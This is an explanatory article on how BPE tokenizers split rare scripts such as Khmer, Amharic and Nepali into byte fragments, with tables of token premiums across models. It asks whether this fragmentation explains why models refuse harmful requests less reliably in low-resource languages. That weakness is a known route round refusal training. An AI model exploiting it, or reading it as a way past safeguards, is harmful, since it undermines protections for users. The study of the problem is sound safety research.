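# Token fragmentation of rare scripts and its effect on language model safety

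## What does it mean for a script to be fragmented into tokens?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text as a sequence of tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a character or even part of a character. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which developers usually choose before they train the model. Common English words are mostly single tokens. Words in Khmer, Burmese or Ethiopic script are often split into several, and even a short word may become ten tokens, none of which means anything alone. Splitting text into many tokens that are smaller than words or characters is called fragmentation.

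Models have also tended to refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training text, and tokenizers fragment many of those languages. It is harder than it looks to tell whether the fragmentation causes the weak refusal, and answering that requires some background on how computers store writing.

### Characters, code points and bytes

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software now uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point, usually written in hexadecimal. Capital A is U+0041 and the Khmer letter ក is U+1780. A reader may see one character where Unicode uses several code points. Khmer and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, are abugidas. Each consonant letter in an abugida has a built-in vowel, and marks attached to the letter indicate other vowels, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms*. These marks have their own code points.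 The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") looks like two or three characters but consists of six code points.

Computers store these numbers as bytes, units of eight bits. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per code point. Ken Thompson devised it in 1992, and *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) gives the current definition. UTF-8 preserves ASCII, an older American code for 128 characters, including the unaccented Latin letters, so any ASCII file is already valid UTF-8 and each English letter takes one byte. Longer sequences use some of their bits to mark where a character starts and how many bytes it has, and the remaining bits store the number.

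| Code points | Bytes | Bits left for the number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 1 | 7 | English letters, digits, basic punctuation |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 2 | 11 | Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew, Arabic, many accented Latin letters |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 3 | 16 | Devanagari, Burmese, Ethiopic, Khmer, most Chinese characters |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 4 | 21 | Emoji, and some living scripts such as Adlam, a West African alphabet from the 1980s |

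In UTF-8, हिन्दी takes 18 bytes, while its Latin spelling, "Hindi", takes five. This gap exists before the text is tokenized, and is a side effect of ASCII characters already having the low numbers, which UTF-8 encodes in fewer bytes.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

A tokenizer could treat every byte as a token, but sequences would be very long. If it treated every word as a token, it couldn't write words missing from its list. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is a compromise between the two, and *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem et al., 2026) describes it as the de facto standard. BPE began in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure counts every adjacent pair of units in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit,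 and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Merges may not cross word boundaries.

The toy corpus contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word starts as single letters plus an end-of-word mark, written here as an underscore. This gives 11 distinct units, and the 16 words contain 95 units in total. The pair e + s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pairs s + t and t + _ are just as frequent, but the code breaks ties by taking the pair it counted first, so it merges e + s first. It performs ten merges in total.

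| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est_ | 6 | newest_ |
| 9 | low + _ | 5 | low_ |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now has 21 entries, and the corpus takes 28 tokens instead of 95. "Low" and "newest" are now single tokens. "Widest" takes three (wi, d, est_), and "lower", the rarest word, takes four (low, e, r, _). The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the same order, so "lowest", which is not in the corpus, becomes low and est_.

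Frequency determines which pairs are merged. In ten merges, no pair that occurs fewer than three times gets a token, and "lower" is split into as few tokens as it is only because it shares three letters with a more common word. If someone added one Khmer word to the corpus, once, it would stay in single characters, because it shares no letters with the other words and its pairs would never be frequent enough to merge. Much the same happens to whole scripts when the vocabulary has 100,000 entries and the corpus is mostly English. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, give the example of "hotel", which English, Spanish, Polish and many other languages spell the same way, so one token can serve them all. Text in other languages doesn't add to the count of the Korean spelling, 호텔. Many current tokenizers also start from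 bytes instead of characters (byte-level BPE), so even a single character from a rare script can be split into several tokens.

### Fertility and tokenization premium

Fertility is the mean number of tokens per word. For the toy corpus it is 28 ÷ 16 = 1.75. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) explains that the lowest possible value, 1, means the vocabulary contains every word in the text.

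Fertility works well enough for comparing two tokenizers on one language, but it is less reliable for comparisons across languages. Petrov and colleagues note that words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages. Some scripts, including Khmer and Burmese, also do not normally mark word boundaries with spaces. Alqahtani and colleagues add that fertility correlates only weakly with how well a model performs.

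The tokenization premium is the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number its English translation takes, so it doesn't rely on counting words. In Shan, a language of Myanmar, one of the words for "you" takes nine tokens in the tokenizer that GPT-4 used in 2023, while the English word takes one, a premium of 9. At a premium of 2, a user who pays by the token pays double for the same content, and the content fills twice as much of the limited text a model can process at once.

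Researchers compare token counts on long parallel texts because a single word is weak evidence. Petrov and colleagues used 2,000 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection that human translators put into 200 languages. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and compared languages by dividing their total token counts. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) computes a ratio for each sentence and averages the ratios, which gives a short sentence as much weight as a long one. Premiums from different papers may therefore differ slightly. Some tokenizers also replace whatever they cannot represent with an "unknown" token, which makes the count look low because part of the text, in some cases up to half, is missing. Câmara leaves such cases blank.

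### Language, script and resource level

"Khmer" names both a language and a script, and people often use it as an example of a language with little data. These are separate properties, and we need to distinguish them to determine whether token fragmentation affects safety.

Resource level is the amount of text in a language that is available for training. A common estimate is the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of pages in one 2026 crawl, based on the archive's own statistics. The estimate is rough because a program assigns each page to its main language, and a page count doesn't measure quality or length.

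Three languages show how the properties come apart:

- Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, uses the Latin script and has little data.
- Hindi uses Devanagari and has a lot of data, at least next to most of the world's languages.
- Khmer uses its own script and has little data.

Comparing Yoruba with Khmer mostly shows the effect of script, and comparing Hindi with Khmer mostly shows the effect of training data. Neither comparison fully isolates one factor. For example, the Yoruba letter ẹ takes three bytes when encoded as a single code point, as many as a Khmer letter.

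A language's script seems to affect fragmentation more than its resource level does. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, ran text in 111 languages through the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that script predicted the token count better than resource level did. Hindi, which they class as high-resource, needed over four times as many tokens as English, far more than many Latin-script languages with less data. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* reports that the tokenization premium for Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, drops sharply when the text is written in Latin letters instead of its native Tifinagh script.

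A tokenizer can, however, keep most Devanagari words whole. *BLOOM* (2022) reports a fertility, or average number of tokens per word, of 1.07 for a Hindi-only tokenizer and 1.15 for an English-only one. A fertility so close to 1 means that nearly every Hindi word stayed whole. A script is therefore fragmented only relative to a particular tokenizer, usually because the tokenizer's vocabulary has few entries for it. Equal training data would not remove all the differences between languages, though. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that single-language tokenizers with the same code, amount of training text and vocabulary size still needed quite different numbers of tokens for the same content. Features of the language itself, and how they interact with the tokenizer's design, account for much of the difference. This matters for the causal question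 because it means that fragmentation is not simply a measure of data scarcity.

### Refusal, and two explanations for its weakness

After its main training, a model predicts text and has no settled habit of declining requests. Developers then train it to refuse by showing it harmful requests with suitable refusals, and afterwards rewarding it for answers that human raters or other models judge better. Most of this training material is in English and a few other well-resourced languages, so refusal in Khmer depends largely on how well the training generalizes. To measure refusal across languages, researchers translate a fixed set of harmful requests into each language and have people or another model label the replies. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Researchers need a separate rate for harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would score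 100% on the harmful ones. They also need a separate label for garbled replies, because a model that fails to understand a request has neither refused it nor helped.

If a model refuses harmful requests less often in heavily fragmented languages, one explanation is that the fragmentation itself is the cause. The model receives a dangerous word as a string of bytes or single letters and has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. If it fails to combine them, or represents the meaning only weakly, it does not recognise the request as harmful, and the refusal it learned in English is not triggered. Under this explanation, scarce data may still be the original cause, since it left the vocabulary with too few entries for the script, but fragmentation is what directly lowers the refusal rate. A better tokenizer should then raise that rate even if the model sees no more text in the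 language.

Under the rival explanation, scarce data fragments the script and, separately, leaves the model with a poor grasp of the language and hardly any examples of refusal in it. Token premiums and refusal rates would then be correlated across languages without either affecting the other. A better tokenizer would let the model process Khmer text in fewer tokens, but it would not make the model safer in Khmer.

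The two explanations lead to different predictions for the three languages. If fragmentation causes the weaker safety, Hindi should be somewhat affected despite having more data, and Yoruba should do better than Khmer. If a lack of data causes it, Hindi should be fairly safe, and Yoruba should be about as weak as Khmer. Comparing three languages can't settle the question, because they differ in many other ways and both explanations could be partly right.

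A cleaner test holds the training data fixed and changes only the tokenizer. Rust and colleagues did this by training new single-language models on the same text, some with a tokenizer made for that language and some with a multilingual one. They tested the models on ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and judging the sentiment of reviews, and concluded that the tokenizer mattered about as much as the amount of training data. Their models were small by today's standards, and none of the tasks tested whether a model would refuse a request.

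## How does a character in a rare script end up as several tokens?

How finely a tokenizer splits a word depends on its vocabulary, which may lack the word's characters, and on a hand-written rule that cuts text into chunks before the tokenizer applies the vocabulary. Scarce training text explains most gaps in a vocabulary, but it doesn't affect the rule, which causes most of the fragmentation in some scripts.

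### Byte fallback

Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, uses the Ethiopic script, also known as Ge'ez. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) describes it as a syllabic abugida in which each character represents a consonant and its vowel. Devanagari usually needs a letter and a separate mark for the same syllable. The greeting ሰላም (*selam*, "peace") therefore has three code points, each of which takes three bytes in UTF-8. The table gives the bytes in hexadecimal, two digits per byte.

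| Character | Sound | Code point | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ሰ | se | U+1230 | E1 88 B0 |
| ላ | la | U+120B | E1 88 8B |
| ም | m | U+121D | E1 88 9D |

A tokenizer that starts from characters has to leave some out, because Unicode defines about 150,000 of them and many vocabularies are smaller than that. With byte fallback, the tokenizer spells each missing character using 256 extra tokens, one for each possible byte value. If the vocabulary lacks all of Ethiopic, ሰላም becomes nine tokens, because each of its three characters takes three bytes in UTF-8.

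In the worst case, where the vocabulary contains none of a script's characters, a word should therefore take as many tokens as it has bytes. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, checked this on TinyLlama, a small open model that uses the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2. Its vocabulary contains no characters from Odia, a script of eastern India. Odia words in the test text averaged 18.1 bytes, and the tokenizer produced 18.02 tokens per word. Raw bytes made up 93.6% of those tokens, and the rest were spaces, digits and punctuation. The same tokenizer produces 1.34 tokens per word in Latin script.

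Covering even part of a script can greatly reduce the number of tokens its text takes. TinyLlama's vocabulary has 30% of the Devanagari code points, presumably the common ones, and Devanagari text takes only 40% as many tokens as it would if each byte were a token. Coverage doesn't match the number of speakers. Telugu has more speakers than Malayalam, but the vocabulary contains 1% of Telugu's code points and 28% of Malayalam's. Pramod thinks coverage depends on how much text in each script is on the web.

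### Byte-level BPE

OpenAI's GPT-2 introduced another approach in 2019. Byte-level BPE starts from the 256 bytes and builds everything else by merging, so it treats a character the way ordinary BPE treats a word. A character becomes a single token only if its bytes occur together often enough in the tokenizer's training text. The number of tokens in ሰላም depends on how far the merging got:

| What the vocabulary contains | Tokens (separated by bars) | Count |
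|---|---|---|
| Single bytes only | E1 \| 88 \| B0 \| E1 \| 88 \| 8B \| E1 \| 88 \| 9D | 9 |
| The pair E1 88 | E1 88 \| B0 \| E1 88 \| 8B \| E1 88 \| 9D | 6 |
| All three characters | ሰ \| ላ \| ም | 3 |
| The whole word | ሰላም | 1 |

In the six-token version, no token is a complete character. Three tokens each hold the first two bytes of a character, and the other three each hold the last byte.

BPE is likely to merge the first two bytes of a three-byte UTF-8 character before it merges all three. The last byte carries only six bits of the code point, so blocks of 64 neighbouring characters share their first two bytes. Every character from U+1200 to U+123F adds to the count of the pair E1 88, while only ሰ adds to the count of E1 88 followed by B0. If the training text contains a little Amharic, the shared pair may be frequent enough to merge when the individual characters are not. The byte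 E1 is even less specific, since Burmese, Khmer and Georgian characters also start with it.

Real vocabularies contain both the six-token and the nine-token pattern. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran public text in 33 languages through the byte-level tokenizers of three recent Chinese models and counted the single-byte tokens that hold part of a longer character. These are their shares of all tokens:

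| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Lao | 16.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Khmer | 12.2% | 50.3% | 96.0% |
| Burmese | 6.4% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Hindi | 0.1% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |

These shares understate the fragmentation because they leave out two-byte fragments. The MiniMax and MiniCPM5 vocabularies have no token for any Lao or Burmese character, yet single bytes make up only 54% to 60% of the tokens. In Khmer, a MiniMax token covers 1.51 bytes on average, or about two tokens per character, as in the six-token version of ሰላም. A MiniCPM5 token covers 1.05 bytes, or close to one token per byte. Two current models can therefore split the same Khmer sentence quite differently, with neither using whole characters.

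Byte-level BPE can also merge bytes across the border between two characters, so a token might contain a full character and the first byte or two of the next. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, found 874 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that mix full and partial characters. A tokenizer they trained only on Thai had 42,831 such tokens, about two thirds of its 64,000-token vocabulary. A few early merges had joined common characters to E0 B8, the first two bytes of many Thai characters. Each of those merges separated the next character from its first two bytes, so later merges had to build on the remaining bytes. Land and Arnett show that a rule against such merges prevents most of this and usually makes the encoded text slightly shorter.

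Most large model families now use byte-level BPE. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, sorted them as follows:

| Method | Model families |
|---|---|
| Byte fallback | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Mixtral, Gemma 1 to 3, Phi-3 |
| Byte-level BPE | OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen, Llama 3, OLMo, the other Phi models, Cohere's Command R |

Meta switched to a byte-level tokenizer with Llama 3. Mistral has done the same with its newer tokenizer, Tekken, which *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists as byte-level. The choice of method hardly matters for a script with very little training text, since a character without its own token becomes bytes either way. Researchers often call both outcomes "byte fallback". *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) uses the term this way for Adlam, a West African alphabet whose letters take four bytes each. It reports that every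 major tokenizer reduces Adlam to bytes, but Fukui tested four tokenizers and inferred this from high token counts instead of inspecting the tokens.

### Pre-tokenization

A larger vocabulary, or more text in the language, can fix everything described so far. The next problem comes earlier in the process.

Most BPE tokenizers first cut text into chunks called pre-tokens, and learn and apply merges only inside each chunk. This keeps phrases such as "the cat" from taking up vocabulary entries. The tokenizer usually makes the cuts with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which characters belong together. GPT-2's pattern splits text into runs of letters, runs of digits, and runs of other characters, which in English are mostly punctuation.

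Unicode classes the vowel signs of abugidas as marks, because a vowel sign can't stand alone. GPT-2's pattern looks only for letters, so it groups vowel signs with the punctuation and ends the chunk at each one. The Nepali word नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali") alternates between letters and marks, and comes out as six chunks:

| Chunk | Code point | Unicode class |
|---|---|---|
| न (na) | U+0928 | letter |
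| ◌े (e) | U+0947 | mark |
| प (pa) | U+092A | letter |
| ◌ा (ā) | U+093E | mark |
| ल (la) | U+0932 | letter |
| ◌ी (ī) | U+0940 | mark |

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, encountered this problem when they built an English–Nepali tokenizer that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed the training text contained too little Nepali, so they raised its share twice, retraining the tokenizer each time, but the number of tokens per word did not change.

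The reason is a simple bound. Let P(s) be the number of pre-tokens in a text s, and T(s) the number of tokens that a BPE tokenizer produces from it. Then

T(s) ≥ P(s).

A string s with P(s) pre-tokens always produces at least P(s) tokens. Before any merging, every pre-token contains at least one token. Each merge replaces two neighbouring tokens inside one pre-token with a single token, so merging can shrink a pre-token to one token but no further, and it never joins tokens from different pre-tokens. The bound holds regardless of the vocabulary size, the training text or the number of merges.

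Byte-level BPE also has an upper limit on tokens, because a text can't have more tokens than bytes. Under GPT-2's pattern, नेपाली must take between 6 and 18 tokens. If the pattern counted marks as part of a word, the range would be 1 to 18. The pattern sets the lower end of the range, and the vocabulary determines where in it a word falls. Regmi and colleagues calculate that for ordinary Nepali text the lower end is 4.67 tokens per word under GPT-2's pattern and 1.14 when marks count as part of a word. GPT-2 uses 10.97 tokens per Nepali word, so its vocabulary leaves words in more pieces than the pattern requires.

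To measure the effect of the pattern alone, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differ only in whether marks can be part of a word. Both tokenizers in a pair used the same 2,000 MB of text, half of it English, and the same vocabulary size of 65,536. The researchers repeated the experiment in five languages and measured tokens per word on FLORES-200:

| Language | Lower bound, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, letters and marks | Change in English tokens per word |
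|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 | +1.6% |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 | +2.2% |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 | +2.1% |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 | +2.2% |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 | +2.4% |

With the letters-only pattern, each tokenizer ended up within 2.2% of its lower bound, though the proof allows a tokenizer to be far above it. They came this close because the pattern had already split the text nearly everywhere it could, which left BPE almost nothing to merge. When the pattern also allowed marks, the Nepali figure fell from 4.78 to 1.58.

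English tokenization got slightly worse, although the new pattern splits English text the same way as before. Once Nepali words stay in single chunks, they become frequent enough to take vocabulary entries that would otherwise have gone to English. English got 0.25% worse when Nepali made up 5% of the training text, and 11% worse when it made up 95%.

The same researchers also trained 14 tokenizers, seven with each pattern, on text that ranged from 5% to 95% Nepali. As the Nepali share rose, tokens per Nepali word fell from 4.84 to 4.76 with the letters-only pattern, a difference of 1.7%, and from 1.97 to 1.47 with the pattern that allowed marks, a difference of 33.9%. The tokenizer that allowed marks and was trained on 5% Nepali needed fewer than half as many tokens per word as the letters-only tokenizer trained on 95% Nepali, which shows that heavy fragmentation doesn't have to come from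 a shortage of data.

The size of the gain in practice is less clear. No general-purpose tokenizer gives half its training text to Nepali, and allowing marks helps less when a language gets a smaller share, because the vocabulary then contains fewer of its words. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses a pattern that allows marks, but its tokenizer still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word. Regmi and colleagues attribute this to how little Devanagari the tokenizer's training text contains.

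Land and Arnett found a similar effect when they trained tokenizers on one multilingual corpus with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o splitting patterns. Only the GPT-4o pattern allows marks inside words. Switching to it from the GPT-4 pattern reduced the tokens per character from 0.51 to 0.32 for Hindi and from 0.43 to 0.32 for Thai. The rate barely changed for Russian, which writes vowels as letters, and Korean, which writes them inside whole-syllable characters.

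GPT-4's pattern, which Llama 3 also uses, lets one non-letter character stand in front of a run of letters, so नेपाली splits into four chunks instead of the six that GPT-2's pattern produces. The splits are no more sensible, because each vowel sign that joins a chunk is grouped with the consonant after it, although it belongs to the one before. But having fewer chunks lowers the minimum number of tokens, so Llama 3 can average 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, which would be impossible with GPT-2's pattern.

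Because the bound requires no training, Regmi and colleagues could calculate it for 26 languages. The letters-only pattern increased the number of chunks in all 17 abugida languages, including 1.47-fold in Tibetan, 5.11-fold in Khmer, 7.58-fold in Burmese and 9.02-fold in Thai. It did not affect Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text. Modern Arabic and Hebrew were almost unaffected, but only because writers normally leave out the vowel marks. When the researchers restored the marks in a sample sentence, the number of chunks rose more than sixfold in both languages. Scripture, poetry and textbooks often include these marks, so a developer who tests a tokenizer on news articles could miss the problem.

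Ethiopic was not among the scripts they tested, but it should avoid this problem. Its characters include their vowels, and Unicode classes them as letters, so a pattern that matches only letters keeps ሰላም in one piece. Amharic and Nepali can therefore have similar token counts for different reasons. Adding Amharic to the tokenizer's training text would give it more tokens for whole Amharic characters and words, but adding Nepali would do almost nothing unless the pattern also changed. Newer tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o and Qwen3.5, allow marks, but those of many widely downloaded models still don't.

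Changing only the pattern would also be a simple way to test the effect on refusal while keeping the training text fixed. Regmi and colleagues trained small language models with their two Nepali tokenizers, but measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they refused requests.

### Tokens that a model has rarely seen

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and adjusts these numbers during training. If a token hardly ever appears in the training text, its embedding stays close to its starting values and carries little information. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for embeddings that had barely changed, and found such under-trained tokens in every model they examined. Models often can't repeat these tokens when asked, and may produce unrelated text instead.

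BPE creates some under-trained tokens because it keeps every intermediate token it builds. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", which almost never occurs without the rest. Partial characters can become under-trained in the same way. If a vocabulary contained every Ethiopic character whole, the token E1 88 would remain but would no longer be used. Land and Bartolo think this explains many of the under-trained partial-character tokens they found. They didn't test how models react to those tokens, because a prompt has to be valid text and a partial character isn't.

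Most single-byte tokens are not under-trained, even though they stand in for rare characters. Zhang and colleagues estimated how often each one appeared in Qwen3.8's training data. The training text isn't public, so they counted bytes in 540 MB of public text and tried six guesses at the mixture. If Qwen3.8 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the figure its developers disclosed for the earlier Qwen3, the typical byte from the upper half of the range would have appeared about 700 million times. The embeddings support this. In all four models they examined, exactly 13 byte tokens were still at their starting values, and those are the 13 bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8. For the others, the frequency implied by Qwen3.8's embeddings matched the count-based estimate to within a factor of four.

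A model that processes Amharic as bytes has seen each byte token often in training, but may rarely have seen the combinations that form Amharic text. The byte B0 ends ሰ and well over a thousand other characters, and most of its appearances in training had nothing to do with Amharic, so its embedding can't carry much information about any one character. The model has to work out the character from three tokens and the word from nine, and how well it does that depends on how much Amharic it was trained on. Neither study tested two-byte fragments such as E1 88, because Zhang and colleagues looked only at single bytes and Land and Bartolo left partial characters out of their prompt tests.

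### Output that isn't valid text

Partial characters also cause trouble when a model writes. A model that can read E1 88 as a token can also output it, and the next token may not complete the character. Firestone and colleagues prove that a model can produce invalid UTF-8 if its vocabulary contains any token that isn't valid UTF-8 by itself, because the model can output that token and stop. This applies to byte fallback as much as to byte-level BPE, because both have tokens for single bytes. Software usually replaces the broken part with the symbol �.

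Sometimes the model's output is correct but the software displays it wrongly. Chat programs show a reply as the model writes it, and several popular systems used to convert each token to text separately. If ሰላም arrives in six tokens, none of which is a complete character, the reader sees a row of replacement symbols. Converting all six together would give the right word. Developers of these systems have since added code that waits until a character is complete. A related bug affected SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar. The old version worked with characters and crashed on all 100 examples in a test that asked for a single emoji. After the researchers rewrote it to work with bytes, it didn't crash on any.

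It is harder to say how often models themselves write broken characters. Moon, Oba and colleagues (*Beyond Perplexity*, 2026) trained a small model (355 million parameters) on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, then tested it by giving it the first bytes of a character that wasn't in its vocabulary. Its ability to predict ordinary text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but its ability to continue characters with valid bytes didn't level off until 4.2 billion. Its training data contained only one four-byte character, an emoji of two hearts. Given only the first byte of other four-byte characters, the model completed that emoji every time.

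They also ran the test on ten open models with one to nine billion parameters. The share of outputs that were fully valid ranged from 0.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 to 89.8% for a Qwen3.5 model. The problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because an output that stops partway through a character counts as invalid. When the researchers gave partial credit for unfinished characters, nine of the ten models scored at least 93%. The prompts were also artificial, since people rarely give a model a third of a character. The study did not test Amharic, Khmer or Burmese. Models might do worse on these because they have seen less of the scripts, or better because they have always had to write them in bytes.

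Some evidence suggests that models get better at spelling characters in bytes with practice. With a sentence as context, Llama 2 completed the right character 33% of the time and Mistral 7B 23%, compared with 0.5% for the larger of the two Qwen3.5 models. Moon and colleagues suggest that a model with a small vocabulary gets more practice because it has to spell characters in bytes more often during training. They also credit the byte fallback method itself, which is doubtful because the classification of Gemma 3, which scored close to zero, is disputed. They class it with the GPT-2-style tokenizers, whereas Firestone and colleagues class it as byte fallback. If Firestone and colleagues are right, vocabulary size fits the results better than the method does.

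### Text that disappears

Spelling a word in bytes is inefficient, but it preserves all the information. Some tokenizers lose information, such as older ones that have no byte tokens and replace text they can't encode with an "unknown" token. Pramod found that the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model that Google released in 2018, needs only 1.10 tokens per Odia word, fewer than it needs for Latin script. But 87.9% of those tokens are the unknown token, so nearly every Odia word becomes the same symbol and no model could tell them apart. Câmara found up to half the text missing with the vocabulary of Tucano, a Brazilian model whose tokenizer was built for Portuguese.

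Counting unknown tokens misses some deleted characters. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (Nawaz, Fareed and Sadaf, 2026) compares 14 existing tokenizers on Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India written mostly in an extended Arabic script. Two of the 14 never produced an unknown token but still deleted characters without warning. One removed up to 0.85% of the characters in a test set, mainly Latin letters in mixed text. The other dropped every instance of one form of the letter *heh*, which occurs in common function words, and so damaged 24.9% of the sentences in a standard benchmark. The researchers found these deletions by converting text to tokens and back, then comparing the result with the original. Their check counts only missing characters, so it would overlook any character that a tokenizer replaced with another.

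Byte-level tokenizers should be able to represent any character, provided that all 256 bytes are in the vocabulary. *TokEval* (2026) reports three that lacked some bytes because the training program added only those that appeared in the training text, which was all English. These tokenizers could not represent any character containing a missing byte. Land and Bartolo found one such gap in a released model, StarCoder2, which has no token for the byte F1 and inserts the end-of-document marker instead. Few people will notice, because F1 begins only characters from a part of Unicode that is almost entirely unused.

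Lost text and fragmented text pose different safety problems. A model that receives a dangerous word as nine bytes might still recognise it, though this is an open question. If the tokenizer has replaced the word with an unknown token, the model cannot recognise it, so we can infer little about its safety training from a failure to refuse.

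## How much do token counts differ between writing systems?

Two research groups published the first broad comparisons in May 2023. Petrov and colleagues ran the FLORES-200 sentences through 17 tokenizers and found the largest gap in Shan, which took 18.76 times as many tokens as English with GPT-2's tokenizer. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues grouped languages by script in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* and found a smaller gap. With ChatGPT's tokenizer, languages that have their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages. The two results are compatible because most Latin-script languages need about twice as many tokens as English.

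The table gives some of Petrov and colleagues' results, all relative to English. Characters here are code points, and the GPT-4 column is for the tokenizer that GPT-4 and ChatGPT used in 2023.

| Language | Script | Characters | Bytes | GPT-2 tokens | GPT-4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| Chinese (simplified) | Chinese | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.21 | 1.91 |
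| Yoruba | Latin | 0.97 | 1.28 | 3.89 | 2.96 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.00 | 2.55 | 7.46 | 4.79 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.67 | 1.72 | 7.79 | 7.68 |
| Odia | Odia | 1.03 | 2.73 | 13.38 | 12.48 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 1.18 | 3.33 | 15.33 | 8.88 |
| Burmese | Burmese | 1.24 | 3.51 | 16.89 | 11.70 |
| Shan | Burmese | 1.42 | 3.94 | 18.76 | 15.05 |

The byte column makes it possible to split a premium into two factors:

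premium = (bytes in the language ÷ bytes in English) × (English bytes per token ÷ the language's bytes per token).

GPT-2's tokenizer produces about 19 times as many tokens for Shan text as for the equivalent English text. The Shan text is 3.94 times as long in bytes, and each English token covers 4.76 times as many bytes as a Shan token on average.

Two languages can have similar premiums without being equally fragmented. Hindi and Amharic have premiums of 7.46 and 7.79 in GPT-2, but the average Hindi token covers about one and a half times as many bytes as the average Amharic token. Amharic's total stays down because it needs only two thirds as many characters as English for the same text. A study that used the premium to test whether fragmentation weakens refusal would therefore treat the two languages as almost equally fragmented.

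A language with a high premium under one tokenizer can have a lower one under another. Petrov and colleagues also tested the tokenizer of NLLB, a translation system that Meta trained on the same 200 languages as FLORES. Shan's premium with that tokenizer was 1.94.

### Audits from 2026

Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts about debugging Python code into five languages and averaged the premium over the texts:

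| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Bengali text takes nearly three times as many tokens with Qwen2.5 or Mistral as with GPT-4o. The Bengali figures are probably a little low for ordinary text, because the translators kept error names and code in English. When Roy and colleagues counted only the items written mostly in Bengali script, the GPT-4o premium for the longer texts rose from 1.50 to 1.79. The GPT-4o premium is similar on other corpora. Câmara reports 1.69 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* reports 1.72 on FLORES.

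GPT-4o's tokenizer has a lower premium than Qwen2.5's for Hindi but a higher one for Amharic. On the Declaration, Câmara measured Hindi premiums of 1.53 for GPT-4o and 5.15 for Qwen2.5, and Amharic premiums of 6.76 for GPT-4o and 3.83 for Qwen2.5. A study of the two languages could therefore find opposite relationships between fragmentation and refusal depending on which model it tested.

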